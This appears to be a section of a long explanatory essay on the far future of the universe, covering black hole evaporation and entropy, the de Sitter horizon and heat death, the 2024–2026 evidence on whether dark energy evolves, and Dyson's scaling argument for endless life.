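Astronomers could see such a burst today only if very small black holes formed in the early universe. One that began with 10^15 grams, the mass of a small mountain, would last about as long as the universe has existed. Nobody knows whether any formed, and so far astronomers have used the radiation they would emit to limit how many there can be.

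How evaporation ends is unknown. The theory treats the hole as a smooth, slowly changing object, an approximation that fails near the Planck mass, about 2 × 10^-5 grams, where gravity itself needs a quantum description. The hole may vanish completely, or it may leave a stable remnant of about the Planck mass, as some theories of quantum gravity predict. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) calls these theories speculative and hard to test. A remnant would make little difference to the supply of free energy, since one left by a solar-mass hole would contain only about 10^-38 of the hole's original mass.

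### Black holes as a source of energy

A solar-mass black hole contains 1.8 × 10^47 joules, about 1,500 times what the Sun radiates in ten billion years, but it releases this energy very slowly. It would take more than 10^30 such holes to match the output of a white dwarf heated by proton decay, which is about 400 watts. Larger holes hold more energy but release it even more slowly.

Spin energy is easier to use than Hawking radiation, because a rotating black hole stores part of its energy outside the horizon, where a machine or a magnetic field can extract it. Apart from the effect of Hawking radiation, the area of a horizon can never shrink, which limits how much energy can be extracted. A hole spinning as fast as possible has half the horizon area of a non-spinning hole of the same mass. Since the area of a non-spinning hole grows as M^2, a hole that loses all its spin must keep at least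 1/√2, or 71 percent, of its mass. Up to 29 percent can therefore be extracted, which is 5 × 10^46 joules for a hole of one solar mass. Observers could extract this energy at whatever rate they chose, but once the spin is gone, only the slow Hawking radiation is left.

They might also speed up the evaporation. Most of the radiation near the horizon falls back in. William Unruh and Robert Wald proposed lowering a box on a rope, filling it with this radiation and pulling it out. According to *Mining Energy from a Black Hole by Strings*, they conjectured that this could extract energy at 3.6 × 10^52 watts, which would use up a solar-mass black hole in five millionths of a second.

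This estimate was far too optimistic because it left out the weight of the equipment. A rope's tension can never exceed its energy per unit length, a limit that all observed matter obeys. *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes* (2012) shows that, under this limit, the horizon in the original scheme swells and swallows the box. Strings running from the horizon to far away could instead carry the radiation out. This is still faster than natural evaporation, but each string carries at most about one particle per thermal time, ħ/(kT), as *Islands Far Outside the Horizon* (2023) explains. For a solar-mass hole, that is one particle every ten-thousandth of a second, or roughly 10^-26 watts per string.

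Mining would let observers spend the energy sooner, but it could not increase the total, which is finite in any comoving volume.

### The entropy budget

Black holes hold almost all the entropy of the matter and radiation in the observable universe. The gas in the Sun has an entropy of roughly 10^58, in units of Boltzmann's constant, while a black hole of the same mass has 10^77. Because a hole's entropy grows as the square of its mass, a few heavy holes hold far more entropy than many light ones. The Milky Way's central hole has about three times the entropy of all the microwave background photons in the observable universe.

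Egan and Lineweaver estimated the entropy of the supermassive black holes in galactic centres at 3 × 10^104 and that of holes left by stars at about 6 × 10^97. The microwave background has 5 × 10^89, relic neutrinos have about the same, and all the stars together have only 10^81. Profumo and colleagues used a newer estimate of how many holes there are of each mass and got 9 × 10^101 for the supermassive ones, about 360 times less. The gap is much wider than the error margins of either study, so the total entropy is uncertain. Supermassive holes still rank first by either estimate, and even the lower figure is more than a trillion times the entropy of the microwave background.

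This shows how far the universe has already run down, but its entropy is still well below the maximum. Evaporation will raise it further. A hole that loses energy E at temperature T loses entropy E/T, whereas the radiation from an ideal black body carries away 4E/(3T). With Page's more exact rates, the radiation has 1.48 times the entropy the hole loses. The excess arises because heat flows from a warm body into colder space.

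That figure ignores the correlations between particles emitted at different times. If evaporation destroys no information, as Page assumes, a complete description of the radiation would include them. With the correlations included, the entropy of the radiation from a hole that formed in a single definite quantum state rises for the first 54 percent of the hole's life and then falls back to zero. But the correlations are spread over all the radiation, so they would not provide a practical way to recover work from it.

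### Why no hole lasts forever

A black hole would not evaporate if its surroundings stayed warm enough. De Sitter space has a minimum temperature of about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin, set by its horizon, and a black hole that cold could in principle stop shrinking. But Easson (2025), in *The fate of Schwarzschild–de Sitter black holes*, proves that a black hole without charge or spin is always hotter than the horizon around it, except in one limiting case.

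The proof is short. Let r be the radius of the hole, R the radius of the cosmological horizon and Λ the cosmological constant, in units where the speed of light is 1. The temperature of each horizon is proportional to its surface gravity, the strength of its pull, which is (1/r − Λr)/2 for the hole and (ΛR − 1/R)/2 for the cosmological horizon. The first minus the second is

(r + R)/2 × (1/(rR) − Λ).

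The equations of gravity also require Λ(r^2 + rR + R^2) = 3. Whenever r and R differ, r^2 + rR + R^2 is greater than 3rR, so ΛrR is less than 1 and the difference is positive. Heat therefore flows from the hole to the cosmological horizon until the hole is gone.

The exception is the largest hole that can fit, the Nariai black hole, for which r equals R. With the observed cosmological constant, its mass is about 2 × 10^22 suns, which is comparable to the mass of all the matter in the observable universe and about twenty billion times the mass of the heaviest holes in the table. Even this hole would probably not last. Easson finds that a slightly smaller hole shrinks further below the maximum size. *Thermodynamics of Schwarzschild-de Sitter black hole* (2007) also concludes that the Nariai hole is unstable, though it notes that a minority of studies disagree. *(Anti-)Evaporation of Schwarzschild-de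 Sitter Black Holes* found holes near the maximum size unexpectedly stable, but identified one kind of disturbance that grows.

A charged black hole might also avoid evaporating, because it can have the same temperature as the cosmological horizon. Real black holes have almost no charge, since they attract particles of the opposite sign. Galaxies are not expected to produce either exception, so all the black holes will evaporate. The expansion of the universe will then thin out their radiation until only empty de Sitter space remains.

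## De Sitter space: the horizon, its temperature and the end of free energy

In 1917 the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter solved Einstein's equations of gravity for a universe that contains a cosmological constant and nothing else. If dark energy is constant, which astronomers have yet to settle, our universe will approach this solution as its matter thins out. De Sitter space has a temperature slightly above absolute zero, so the universe will never cool completely. But this heat cannot drive an engine, because there will be nothing colder for it to flow to.

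### Exponential expansion and the horizon

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, put the density of dark energy at about 6 × 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, the mass of three or four hydrogen atoms. Once everything else has thinned out, this is the total density ρ, and the equation H^2 = 8πGρ/3 gives an expansion rate H of about 1.8 × 10^-18 per second. Distances then grow by that same fraction every second, so their growth is exponential. They increase by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time 1/H, or about 17.5 billion years.

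The expansion is not yet exactly exponential, because matter still makes up about 30 percent of the total density. Busha and colleagues calculated that its deviation from exponential growth shrinks by a factor of e every 5.6 billion years.

A constant expansion rate H also creates a horizon. Suppose a ray of light is heading towards us from a distance d. It travels through space at the speed of light, c, while the expansion carries it away at a speed of Hd, so its distance from us changes at the rate Hd − c. If d is less than c/H, the ray gets closer, the expansion carries it away more and more slowly, and it eventually reaches us. If d is more than c/H, the ray recedes ever faster. A ray at exactly c/H, the distance of the horizon, stays there forever.

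This distance, 1.66 × 10^26 metres or 17.5 billion light-years, is the event horizon. It is constant because c and H are. Profumo and colleagues calculate that the horizon is now 16.7 billion light-years away. It is still moving outwards slightly because the expansion rate has not quite fallen to its final value.

The horizon stays at a fixed distance while galaxies move out through it, and their light reaches us at ever longer wavelengths. Krauss and Starkman estimate that light from objects now more than about 30 million light-years away will be stretched 5,000-fold in 150 billion years, and by the same factor again every 150 billion years after that. In a little over two trillion years, even their most energetic gamma rays would have wavelengths longer than the width of the horizon. *The expanding universe* (2017) remarks that astronomers then would need ancient writings to do cosmology.

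In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, Lisa Dyson, Kleban and Susskind argue that physics should describe only an observer's causal patch, the region with which she can exchange signals. In de Sitter space, the patch is a ball with the observer at its centre and the horizon as its edge. They compare this patch to a sealed box of gas. A comoving volume, by contrast, keeps growing and soon extends far beyond any one patch.

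### Why the starting point hardly matters

A universe might begin with matter in clumps, or expand faster in one direction than in another. According to the cosmic no-hair conjecture, a cosmological constant erases nearly all such differences. The name comes from black holes, which are said to have "no hair" because they settle into a state with no features except mass, spin and charge.

*Cosmic Equilibration* (Carroll and Chatwin-Davies, 2017) describes the best-known proof that a universe will approach de Sitter space, by Robert Wald. It covers universes that are the same everywhere but may expand at different rates in different directions. Such a universe approaches de Sitter space if it starts out expanding, has a positive cosmological constant, and contains only matter whose gravity attracts and whose energy never flows faster than light. The exception is a universe with positively curved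 space and so much matter that it collapses before the cosmological constant dominates.

The theorem holds because expansion dilutes everything except the cosmological constant. The square of the average expansion rate depends on the densities of the cosmological constant and matter, plus a term for the unevenness of the expansion. The matter density falls as 1/a^3 and the unevenness term at least as fast as 1/a^2, where a is the scale factor. Ten e-folds, or 175 billion years, therefore reduce the unevenness term by a factor of at least 485 million.

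Clumpy universes are harder to treat. *Mathematical General Relativity* (2018) reports Helmut Friedrich's proof that de Sitter space without matter is stable against small disturbances, but lists the general clumpy case as an important open problem. *A de Sitter no-hair theorem for 3+1d Cosmologies* (Creminelli, Hershkovits and colleagues, 2020) proves the result for some highly symmetric clumpy universes. *Cosmic no-hair in spherically symmetric black hole spacetimes* (2018) explains that the conjecture also needs an exception for some observers when black holes are present, because space near a black hole does not come to resemble de Sitter space.

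These gaps matter little for our own universe, which is already very smooth on large scales and whose galaxy groups are moving apart. The Local Group's mass, about 2 × 10^12 solar masses, is only about 4 × 10^-11 of the mass equivalent of the dark energy that will lie within our horizon. Space around the group will therefore be almost exactly de Sitter space long before its last black hole evaporates.

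### The temperature of the horizon

In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that an observer in de Sitter space would detect thermal radiation that seems to come from the horizon. The temperature follows from the same rule as for a black hole, in which it is proportional to surface gravity. For a cosmological horizon of radius R, the surface gravity is (ΛR − 1/R)/2, where Λ is the cosmological constant and the speed of light is 1. In empty space ΛR^2 = 3, so this equals 1/R, which is the expansion rate H. The temperature is

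T = ħH/(2πk).

Here ħH is 1.9 × 10^-52 joules, and 2πk is 8.7 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Dividing the first by the second gives a temperature of 2.2 × 10^-30 kelvin. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* gives 2.3 × 10^-30 kelvin, which corresponds to a slightly faster expansion.

The radiation arises because a quantum field, even in the vacuum, is correlated between different places, including places on opposite sides of the horizon. An observer has access only to the part of the field on her own side, and that part alone has the same description as a field at a definite temperature.

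The radiation is very faint. Its typical wavelength is about 140 billion light-years, eight times the distance to the horizon. The ordinary formula for thermal radiation, which is only a rough guide at such wavelengths, gives an average of 0.004 photons inside the horizon. *Observational Implications of Cosmological Event Horizons* points out that expansion cools the microwave background but not this radiation, because quantum fluctuations keep replenishing it.

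Nobody can measure a temperature this low today, so the case for it rests on theory, as it does for black holes. *Cosmological horizons radiate* (2021) extends the temperature formula from de Sitter space to any flat expanding space. Physicists broadly agree that a detector would register the heat, but Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014) argue in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* that nothing happens without a detector.

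### When the microwave background disappears

The microwave background is now at 2.725 kelvin, about 1.2 × 10^30 times the horizon's temperature. The two temperatures will be equal once distances have grown by this factor, which takes 69 e-folds (the natural logarithm of 1.2 × 10^30), or about 1.2 trillion years.

Zibin, Moss and Scott (2007) round the date to a trillion years and explain in *The Evolution of the Cosmic Microwave Background* why even a better instrument could not detect the background after that. The frequency of each wave falls exponentially, so the number of oscillations still to come is finite. Once the wavelength is well beyond the horizon distance, an observer could wait forever without seeing one complete oscillation. Astronomers inside a galaxy would lose the background even earlier, when its frequency became too low to pass through the gas between the stars.

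The matter between galaxies thins out on a similar timescale. Busha and colleagues assume about one particle per cubic metre today and find that after roughly 1.06 trillion years, the volume within the horizon will contain less than one particle.

Galaxies will still be far from equilibrium at that point. The smallest stars will have most of their lifetimes left, and their light will keep the surroundings warmer than the horizon. As *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* notes, these later sources of radiation delay the final temperature by many orders of magnitude. Black holes delay it longest, since one of 10^11 solar masses takes 10^100 years to evaporate, about 10^88 times as long as the microwave background takes to fade.

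After the last black hole has evaporated, its radiation disappears quickly. A photon with the Planck energy, roughly the highest that known physics can describe, has a wavelength of 10^-34 metres. The expansion of space stretches this to the size of the horizon in about 139 e-folds, or 2.4 trillion years. If protons are stable, though, cold iron stars could outlast the black holes, and a patch with one at its centre would stay occupied for far longer.

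### The entropy of the horizon

Gibbons and Hawking also assigned the horizon an entropy, again by the rule for black holes:

S = kc^3A/(4Għ).

Here A is the area of the horizon, 3.4 × 10^53 square metres, and Għ/c^3 is 2.6 × 10^-70 square metres. The entropy is therefore 3.3 × 10^122 in units of Boltzmann's constant. This is about 10^18 times Egan and Lineweaver's estimate for all the supermassive black holes in the observable universe.

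No black hole can raise the total entropy above this value. For a hole of radius r inside a horizon of radius R, the equations of gravity require Λ(r^2 + rR + R^2) = 3, so r^2 + R^2 = 3/Λ − rR. The entropies of the hole and the horizon are proportional to r^2 and R^2, so their sum is always less than in empty space, where r is zero and R^2 is 3/Λ. This calculation is for a hole without spin or charge, but Maeda, Koike and colleagues prove the same limit more generally in *Upper bound for entropy in asymptotically de Sitter space-time*, assuming that energy never flows faster than light and that singularities are always hidden behind horizons.

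Albrecht (2009), in *de Sitter equilibrium as a fundamental framework for cosmology*, explains that any mass placed in de Sitter space makes the horizon shrink, and that the horizon loses more entropy than the mass adds. Even a black hole of one solar mass, which adds 10^77 units of entropy, removes 6 × 10^99 from the horizon. Albrecht finds that similar arguments apply to ordinary matter and to evenly spread radiation.

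Carroll and Chatwin-Davies reasoned in the opposite direction. They assumed the combined entropy of horizon and matter keeps rising towards a finite maximum, and showed that an evenly filled, flat universe must then become de Sitter space, even if it expands at different rates in different directions. Their proof uses neither Einstein's equations nor a cosmological constant, but it relies on a version of the second law for expanding universes that nobody has proved in general.

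The maximum entropy applies to what one observer can reach. *Unbounded entropy in spacetimes with positive cosmological constant* notes that the entropy of space as a whole may have no limit.

### Why a warm universe yields no work

An engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest into something colder. *Energy Layers and Quasi-Superradiant Heat Engines of Schwarzschild Black Holes* (2026) derives the limit on this work when the hot body is a black hole. A black hole that gives up energy E at temperature T loses entropy E/T. By the second law, the waste heat must add at least that much entropy to the surroundings. If the surroundings are at temperature T', the waste heat is at least ET'/T, so the work is at most E(1 − T'/T).

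While black holes last, the horizon is so cold that this limit allows almost all their heat to be turned into work. A hole of one solar mass is at 6 × 10^-8 kelvin, so an ideal engine would waste only about 4 × 10^-23 of the energy. But the heat need not do any work on its way to the horizon. *de Sitter Black Holes, Schottky Peaks, and Continuous Heat Engines* (2019) treats the hole and the horizon as a hot and a cold bath, and finds that for a hole without spin or charge, all the heat passes from one to the other without doing work.

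Once the black holes have evaporated, the horizon is the only source of heat. T and T' are then equal, so no work can be extracted. Observers could cool a region with a refrigerator, but running it would use at least as much work as an engine could recover from the temperature difference. Krauss and Starkman therefore treat the horizon temperature as the lowest at which life could operate without refrigeration.

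The same result follows from the entropy of the horizon. Matter with energy E and entropy S reduces the horizon's entropy by E/T, where T is now the horizon temperature, and adds S of its own. The total entropy is therefore E/T − S below its maximum. Multiplying this difference by T gives E − TS, the free energy of the matter. A patch at maximum entropy has no free energy and has reached heat death, at a temperature of 2.2 × 10^-30 kelvin.

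### Empty, in equilibrium, at maximum entropy

De Sitter space is empty, in equilibrium and at maximum entropy. People often use these descriptions of the final state interchangeably, but a state can have some of these properties without the others.

A patch containing one solar-mass black hole is almost perfectly empty, since the hole accounts for only about one part in 5 × 10^22 of the patch's energy. But the patch is not in equilibrium, because heat keeps flowing from the hole to the horizon, and observers could live on that heat.

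A charged black hole at the same temperature as the horizon would be in thermal equilibrium with it, absorbing as much heat as it emitted. But the patch would not be empty, and its entropy would be below the maximum.

Entropy can also be close to its maximum while much is still happening. Profumo and colleagues put the entropy of today's horizon at 2.99 × 10^122, about 91 percent of its final value, yet most of the starlight that red dwarfs will ever produce is still to come.

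## Whether dark energy is constant

The horizon, its temperature and the 17.5-billion-year e-fold all depend on dark energy having a constant density. Until 2024, observations gave little reason to doubt that. Since then, galaxy maps combined with supernova data have hinted that the density peaked a few billion years ago and is now falling, but the evidence is still too weak to count as a discovery.

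### The equation of state

Cosmologists describe dark energy by its equation of state, w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. When distances grow by a small fraction, the density of dark energy changes by −3(1 + w) times that fraction. A cosmological constant has w = −1, so its density stays the same. If w is above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands. If w is below −1, it gets denser, which physicists call phantom behaviour.

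Since w may itself change and no accepted theory predicts how, most analyses use a simple formula:

w = w0 + wa(1 − a).

The scale factor a is 1 today, so w0 is the present value of w, and wa sets how different it was in the past. A cosmological constant has w0 = −1 and wa = 0. One of the fits described below gives w0 = −0.82 and wa = −0.65. With these values, dark energy grew denser until w crossed −1 about four billion years ago, when cosmic distances were 72 percent of what they are now. Dark energy was then about 9 percent denser than today, and it has been thinning since.

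### How the measurements work together

Expansion stretches the light from a distant galaxy, and the amount of this stretching, called the redshift, shows how much the universe has grown since the light left. The faster the universe was expanding, the less time that growth took and the shorter the distance the light travelled. Astronomers can therefore use distances at many redshifts to work out how the expansion rate changed over time. The rate at each time depends on how much matter and dark energy there was.

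Astronomers use galaxy maps to measure distances. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a particular distance apart, now about 480 million light-years. The smaller this separation looks on the sky, the farther away the galaxies are. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has made the most precise measurements of this kind.

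Type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarfs, all have nearly the same peak brightness after some corrections, so those that look fainter are farther away. They are most useful for the past five billion years, for which galaxy maps cover too small a volume to measure the ruler well. The microwave background fixes the length of the ruler and the density of matter in the early universe, when dark energy was negligible.

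The standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, combines a cosmological constant (Λ) with cold dark matter. Lahav and Shah (2026) explain in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* that the model fits each of the three data sets well, but with a different amount of matter each time. With the amount inferred from the microwave background, the model predicts distances about 2 percent too large for DESI's galaxies, out to those whose light left eight billion years ago, and about 2 percent too small for nearby supernovae. Both differences make sense if the universe expanded slightly faster than predicted in the past and is expanding slightly slower than predicted now, as it would if dark energy had recently thinned out.

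### The evidence from 2025 to 2026

Physicists measure the strength of such evidence in sigmas (σ). If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a deviation of at least 3σ about once in 370 trials. The usual threshold for a discovery is 5σ, a level that chance would reach about once in 1.7 million trials.

In March 2025 the DESI team published distances based on three years of observations and 14 million galaxies. When the team combined these distances with microwave background data alone, the evidence for evolving dark energy was 3.1σ. Adding supernovae changed this to between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which of three supernova catalogues the team used.

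Later corrections brought the catalogues into closer agreement, as Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Supernovae Unite*. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey (DES), a project that mapped the southern sky from Chile, recalibrated the brightness measurements from different telescopes and replaced an approximate formula for dust with the exact one. Another team remeasured the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies in the other two catalogues, because supernovae in more massive galaxies differ slightly in brightness from those in less massive ones.

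| Supernova catalogue | With DESI's first-year data (2024) | With three-year data (March 2025) | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| DES | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The significance of the DES result fell by 1σ even though the values of w0 and wa from its supernovae alone moved by less than 0.2σ. Each kind of data allows a long, narrow band of values for w0 and wa, and the bands cross at an angle, so a small shift in one band can move the crossing point a long way.

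In 2026 DES also published its final analysis of six years of data on the positions and shapes of galaxies. Lahav and Shah report that combining it with DESI's distances and the corrected DES supernovae, without the microwave background, gives w = −0.96 ± 0.03 if w is assumed to be constant. This is just over 1σ from the −1 of a cosmological constant. Dark energy could still be evolving, because a w that rose from below −1 to above it could average about −1. But Lahav and Shah count the result in favour of a constant, since there is no obvious reason why an evolving dark energy should have that average.

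DESI's next measurement, in July 2026, moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, used light from more than 820,000 distant objects, mostly quasars (very bright galactic centres). Hydrogen along the way absorbs some of this light, so the pattern of absorption maps the gas as it was about 11 billion years ago. On average, structures in the gas should extend as far along our line of sight as across it. If they appear stretched or squashed, the expansion history used to draw the map is wrong.

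This test measured the shape to 1 percent, about twice as precisely as the sound-wave ruler had done with the same data. The result agrees with ΛCDM to within 0.5σ but differs by about 2σ from the evolving model that best fits the other data. Including it lowered the evidence from DESI and the microwave background from 3.2σ to 2.7σ. With the DES supernovae added, the evidence fell from 3.4σ to 3.2σ. (The starting figures are a little higher than the earlier ones because the team used newer microwave background data.)

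Omori, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SPT-3G D1*, have since used the South Pole Telescope to measure how the gravity of matter bends the microwave background radiation on its way to us. When they combined their map with DESI's distances and other microwave background data, the evidence for evolving dark energy was also weaker, at only about 2σ.

These two measurements also weaken a separate argument against a cosmological constant, which comes from neutrinos. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three types of neutrino add up to at least 0.058 electronvolts. An earlier combination of data put the total below 0.048 if dark energy is constant, which contradicts the experiments, but allowed up to 0.129 if dark energy evolves. Assuming a constant, Adame and colleagues put the limit at 0.059 and Omori and colleagues put it at 0.072, so the conflict has largely gone.

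In September 2026 Camilleri and colleagues merged the Pantheon+ and DES catalogues into a set of 2,884 supernovae, called Unite, and analysed them in the same way. Combining these supernovae with galaxy maps and the microwave background, but not DESI's July measurement, they found w0 = −0.86 and wa = −0.60. This result favours evolving dark energy at 3.3σ or 3.1σ, depending on the statistical method.

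### Why the same data give different verdicts

Two papers from November 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the evidence for evolving dark energy. In *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026) considered whether the surveys' error estimates might be wrong. They let the size of the errors and the correlations between supernova catalogues vary, and found that the preference for evolving dark energy survived at about 3 to 4σ. In *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, Efstathiou (2026) found a preference of only 1.6σ with the Unite supernovae and 2.0σ with those from DES. Without the nearest DES supernovae, the DES figure fell to 0.25σ.

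Much of this gap arises because Efstathiou's three figures leave out the microwave background. When Adame and colleagues combined only DESI and the DES supernovae, they got 2.1σ, almost the same as Efstathiou's result. Getting from 2σ to 3σ requires trusting the matter density inferred from the microwave background, which is about 2σ higher than the value from galaxies and supernovae.

That density depends on the optical depth, τ, which is hard to measure. Early stars and galaxies stripped electrons from the gas around them, and τ measures the small part of the microwave background that these electrons scattered. A higher τ implies less matter, which would bring the data sets into closer agreement. The Planck satellite's measurements of polarisation put τ at about 0.06, and Lahav and Shah note that a value above 0.07 would make ΛCDM the better model. Efstathiou found that the density of matter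 from one combination of microwave background data differs from the value given by DESI and Unite by 3.1σ with τ set near the Planck value, but by only 1.3σ with τ left free. However, when Adame and colleagues dropped the Planck polarisation data, τ rose to 0.09 and the resulting density of matter disagreed with the supernova data.

The drop to 0.25σ has a different cause, the removal of nearby supernovae. DES observed only distant supernovae and took the 187 nearby ones in its catalogue from other surveys. Efstathiou argues that the brightness of near and distant supernovae must match to about 1 percent before anyone can claim that dark energy evolves. However, removing the nearby ones also removes much of the information about the past 1.3 billion years, when a recent change would show most clearly. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, describes a similar test on DESI's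 first-year data, in which nearly all the evidence disappeared, and points out that either a real change or a calibration error could produce this result. The Unite figure of 1.6σ is more informative, because that catalogue has 545 nearby supernovae from a wider range of surveys.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the statistical method. Lahav and Shah report that a 3.2σ result corresponds to odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of evolving dark energy once the calculation accounts for the model's two extra parameters. Their verdict is "Not Proven". They expect the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, with follow-up by other telescopes, to collect about a hundred times as many supernovae as all previous surveys. If w0 and wa stay close to current estimates, three years of its data would probably be enough to reach 5σ.

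The evidence does not yet justify giving up premise 1, but it does make the premise less certain than it seemed in 2023.

### Why the past does not fix the future

Even a 5σ result would not establish how the universe ends. The formula for w describes the past, and nothing in physics requires it to hold in the future. With w0 = −0.82 and wa = −0.65, w would reach about 5 by the time distances had grown tenfold, and would keep rising without limit. As an illustration, Lahav and Shah extend a similar fit into the future and find that dark energy fades, matter dominates again in about six billion years, and the expansion rate falls towards zero.

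Predicting how dark energy will change requires a theory of what it is. Most theories use a scalar field, which has a single value at each point in space. The field's potential gives the energy of empty space for each of those values. The field tends to roll towards lower energy, like a ball on a hillside, while the expansion of the universe acts as friction. The field behaves like a cosmological constant as long as it hardly moves, but dark energy becomes less dense once the field rolls.

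García-García, Ferreira and Wolf (2026) show in *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* that we can observe only a small part of the field's potential. In their examples, the field has moved by only about a tenth of the Planck mass, the natural unit for such fields, in the whole history of the universe. Very different potentials look the same over so short a range. They expect this problem to persist with the next generation of surveys. They also find that the simplest scalar fields fit the data barely better than a constant. But finding that w is exactly −1 today would not prove that dark energy is constant, because friction might be holding in place a field that will roll later.

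The outcome depends on the lowest energy the field can reach. If that energy is positive, the field eventually settles there and acts as a smaller cosmological constant. If its density were a quarter of today's dark energy density, the final expansion rate would be half what the constant model predicts. Each e-fold of expansion would take 35 billion years, and the horizon would be twice as far away and half the temperature. The universe would still become de Sitter space, so the Boltzmann brain argument would still apply, but over longer times.

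If dark energy instead falls to zero, the universe keeps expanding, but more and more slowly. The horizon therefore cools towards absolute zero, and there is no lasting de Sitter epoch.

A negative minimum leads to collapse. Matter and radiation thin out as space expands, but the negative energy does not, so the total density eventually reaches zero. The expansion then stops, because the square of the expansion rate, H^2, is proportional to that density. Gravity pulls everything back together in a big crunch.

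If phantom dark energy kept getting denser, it could instead tear even atoms apart in a "big rip". The fits above give this little support, since they put w above −1 today.

### Two models that predict collapse

Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, calculate when a big crunch would occur. In their model, dark energy is the sum of a cosmological constant and an axion, a very light scalar field whose potential rises and falls like a cosine wave. In units where the total density of the universe today is 1, the best fit gives the axion +2.33 and the constant −1.61, for a total dark energy density of 0.72. As the axion moves down its potential, its positive contribution shrinks and the negative constant comes to dominate. Distances grow to 1.69 times their present size about 11 billion years from now. The universe then contracts and collapses at an age of 33.3 billion years,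 less than 20 billion years from now. A red dwarf with 0.1 times the Sun's mass would by then have used less than one percent of its life.

This date is too uncertain to justify three digits. Luu and colleagues get a constant of −0.69 and a universe that lasts 40.3 billion years if they use the average values allowed by the data instead of the best-fitting ones. The data also allow a constant of zero, with no collapse. Luu and colleagues fitted positive and negative constants separately, because computer runs that allowed both got stuck near the positive solution. They prefer the negative one because it fits the DES data better, but those data predate the recalibration that lowered the evidence that dark energy evolves from 4.2σ to 3.2σ.

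Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, estimated the probability of collapse in another model. Their field starts near the top of a hill and rolls into a valley, with the potential

V = V0 − μ^2φ^2/2 + λφ^4/4.

Here φ is the field's value, V0 is the height of the hilltop, and μ and λ set the shape of the slope. The bottom of the valley is at φ = v, where v = μ/√λ, and its height is V0 − μ^2v^2/4. They found a 93.8 percent probability that this height is negative. In 81.6 percent of cases the potential is already negative, though the total energy density is still positive because of matter and the field's motion. In another 12.2 percent the potential becomes negative later.

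Most of that 93.8 percent appears to come from the parameter ranges they chose before looking at the data. They gave equal weight to every power of ten in v, up to 100 Planck masses. The data rule out only values of v below about 0.08 Planck masses. For the values of V0 and μ that the fit allows, any v above about 0.2 makes the bottom of the valley negative. So nearly all of the roughly three powers of ten still open to v lead to collapse. A smaller maximum for v would have given a lower probability.

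The best-fitting point has a positive minimum, so it leads to de Sitter space. It also requires the field to have started within 10^−46 Planck masses of the hilltop, which Gialamas calls unexplained. Like the axion model, this one was fitted to the DES supernova data from before the recalibration. The model gives no date for the collapse.

### De Sitter space in string theory

Some physicists doubt for theoretical reasons that premise 1 can be true. Luu and colleagues note that string theory, a candidate for a quantum theory of gravity, readily produces spaces with a negative cosmological constant, but that spaces with a long-lived positive one are hard to construct. In 2018 Georges Obied, Hirosi Ooguri, Lev Spodyneiko and Cumrun Vafa conjectured that such spaces are impossible because wherever the potential is positive, its slope must be at least roughly equal to its height in Planck units.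 Dark energy would then have to change over time, and the universe could never settle into de Sitter space. In 2019 Alek Bedroya and Vafa proposed a related conjecture, that expansion can never stretch the smallest possible quantum fluctuations beyond the horizon. At the expansion rate of the de Sitter epoch, that would limit the epoch to about 140 e-folds, or 2.4 trillion years.

Frederik Denef, Arthur Hebecker and Timm Wrase soon pointed out that the 2018 conjecture conflicts with the known Higgs field, whose potential has a hilltop where the slope is zero. Its supporters have since revised it to allow sharply curved hilltops, but it still rules out valleys with positive energy. Other critics, including Renata Kallosh and Andrei Linde, argue that such valleys exist in string theory. They cite a construction they published with two colleagues in 2003, in which de Sitter space lasts an extremely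 long time but not forever, because it can undergo vacuum decay. Supporters of the conjecture question the approximations behind that construction, and neither side has a proof.

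## Whether ordinary observers could last forever

Constant dark energy will leave each group of galaxies alone inside its horizon with a fixed amount of fuel. Under premise 2, the observers there eventually use it up, so only a finite number of them ever live. They might avoid this if each thought used less energy than the one before. The fixed supply could then power infinitely many thoughts, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2.

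### Dyson's plan for endless life

In *Time Without End*, Freeman Dyson worked out a plan for life to last forever in a universe without a cosmological constant. He began by asking whether consciousness depends on the particular molecules in a brain or only on how they are arranged. If it depends on the molecules, life needs liquid water and a steady supply of free energy, and it must end when its galaxy's supply runs out. Dyson assumed that only the arrangement matters, in which case life could move into computers or clouds of charged dust.

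Dyson then proposed a scaling law. Suppose someone copies a creature quantum state by quantum state, but makes every energy in the copy a tenth as large and its surroundings a tenth as warm. Under his hypothesis, the copy is alive and has the same experiences, only ten times more slowly. This is plausible because the energy differences within a quantum system set the pace at which it changes, but nobody can test it yet. The hypothesis compares different creatures, each built for its own temperature, so it does not describe a lizard that cools down overnight.

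Under this law, a creature's rate of thought is proportional to its temperature T. Each moment of experience produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q, which Dyson called the creature's complexity. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, so if a moment lasts one second, Q is about 10^23 bits. For the whole human species it is about 10^33. Each moment uses energy proportional to QT, so the power a creature needs is proportional to T^2. At a tenth of the temperature, a creature thinks a tenth as fast, needs a hundredth of the power, and uses a tenth of the energy for each thought.

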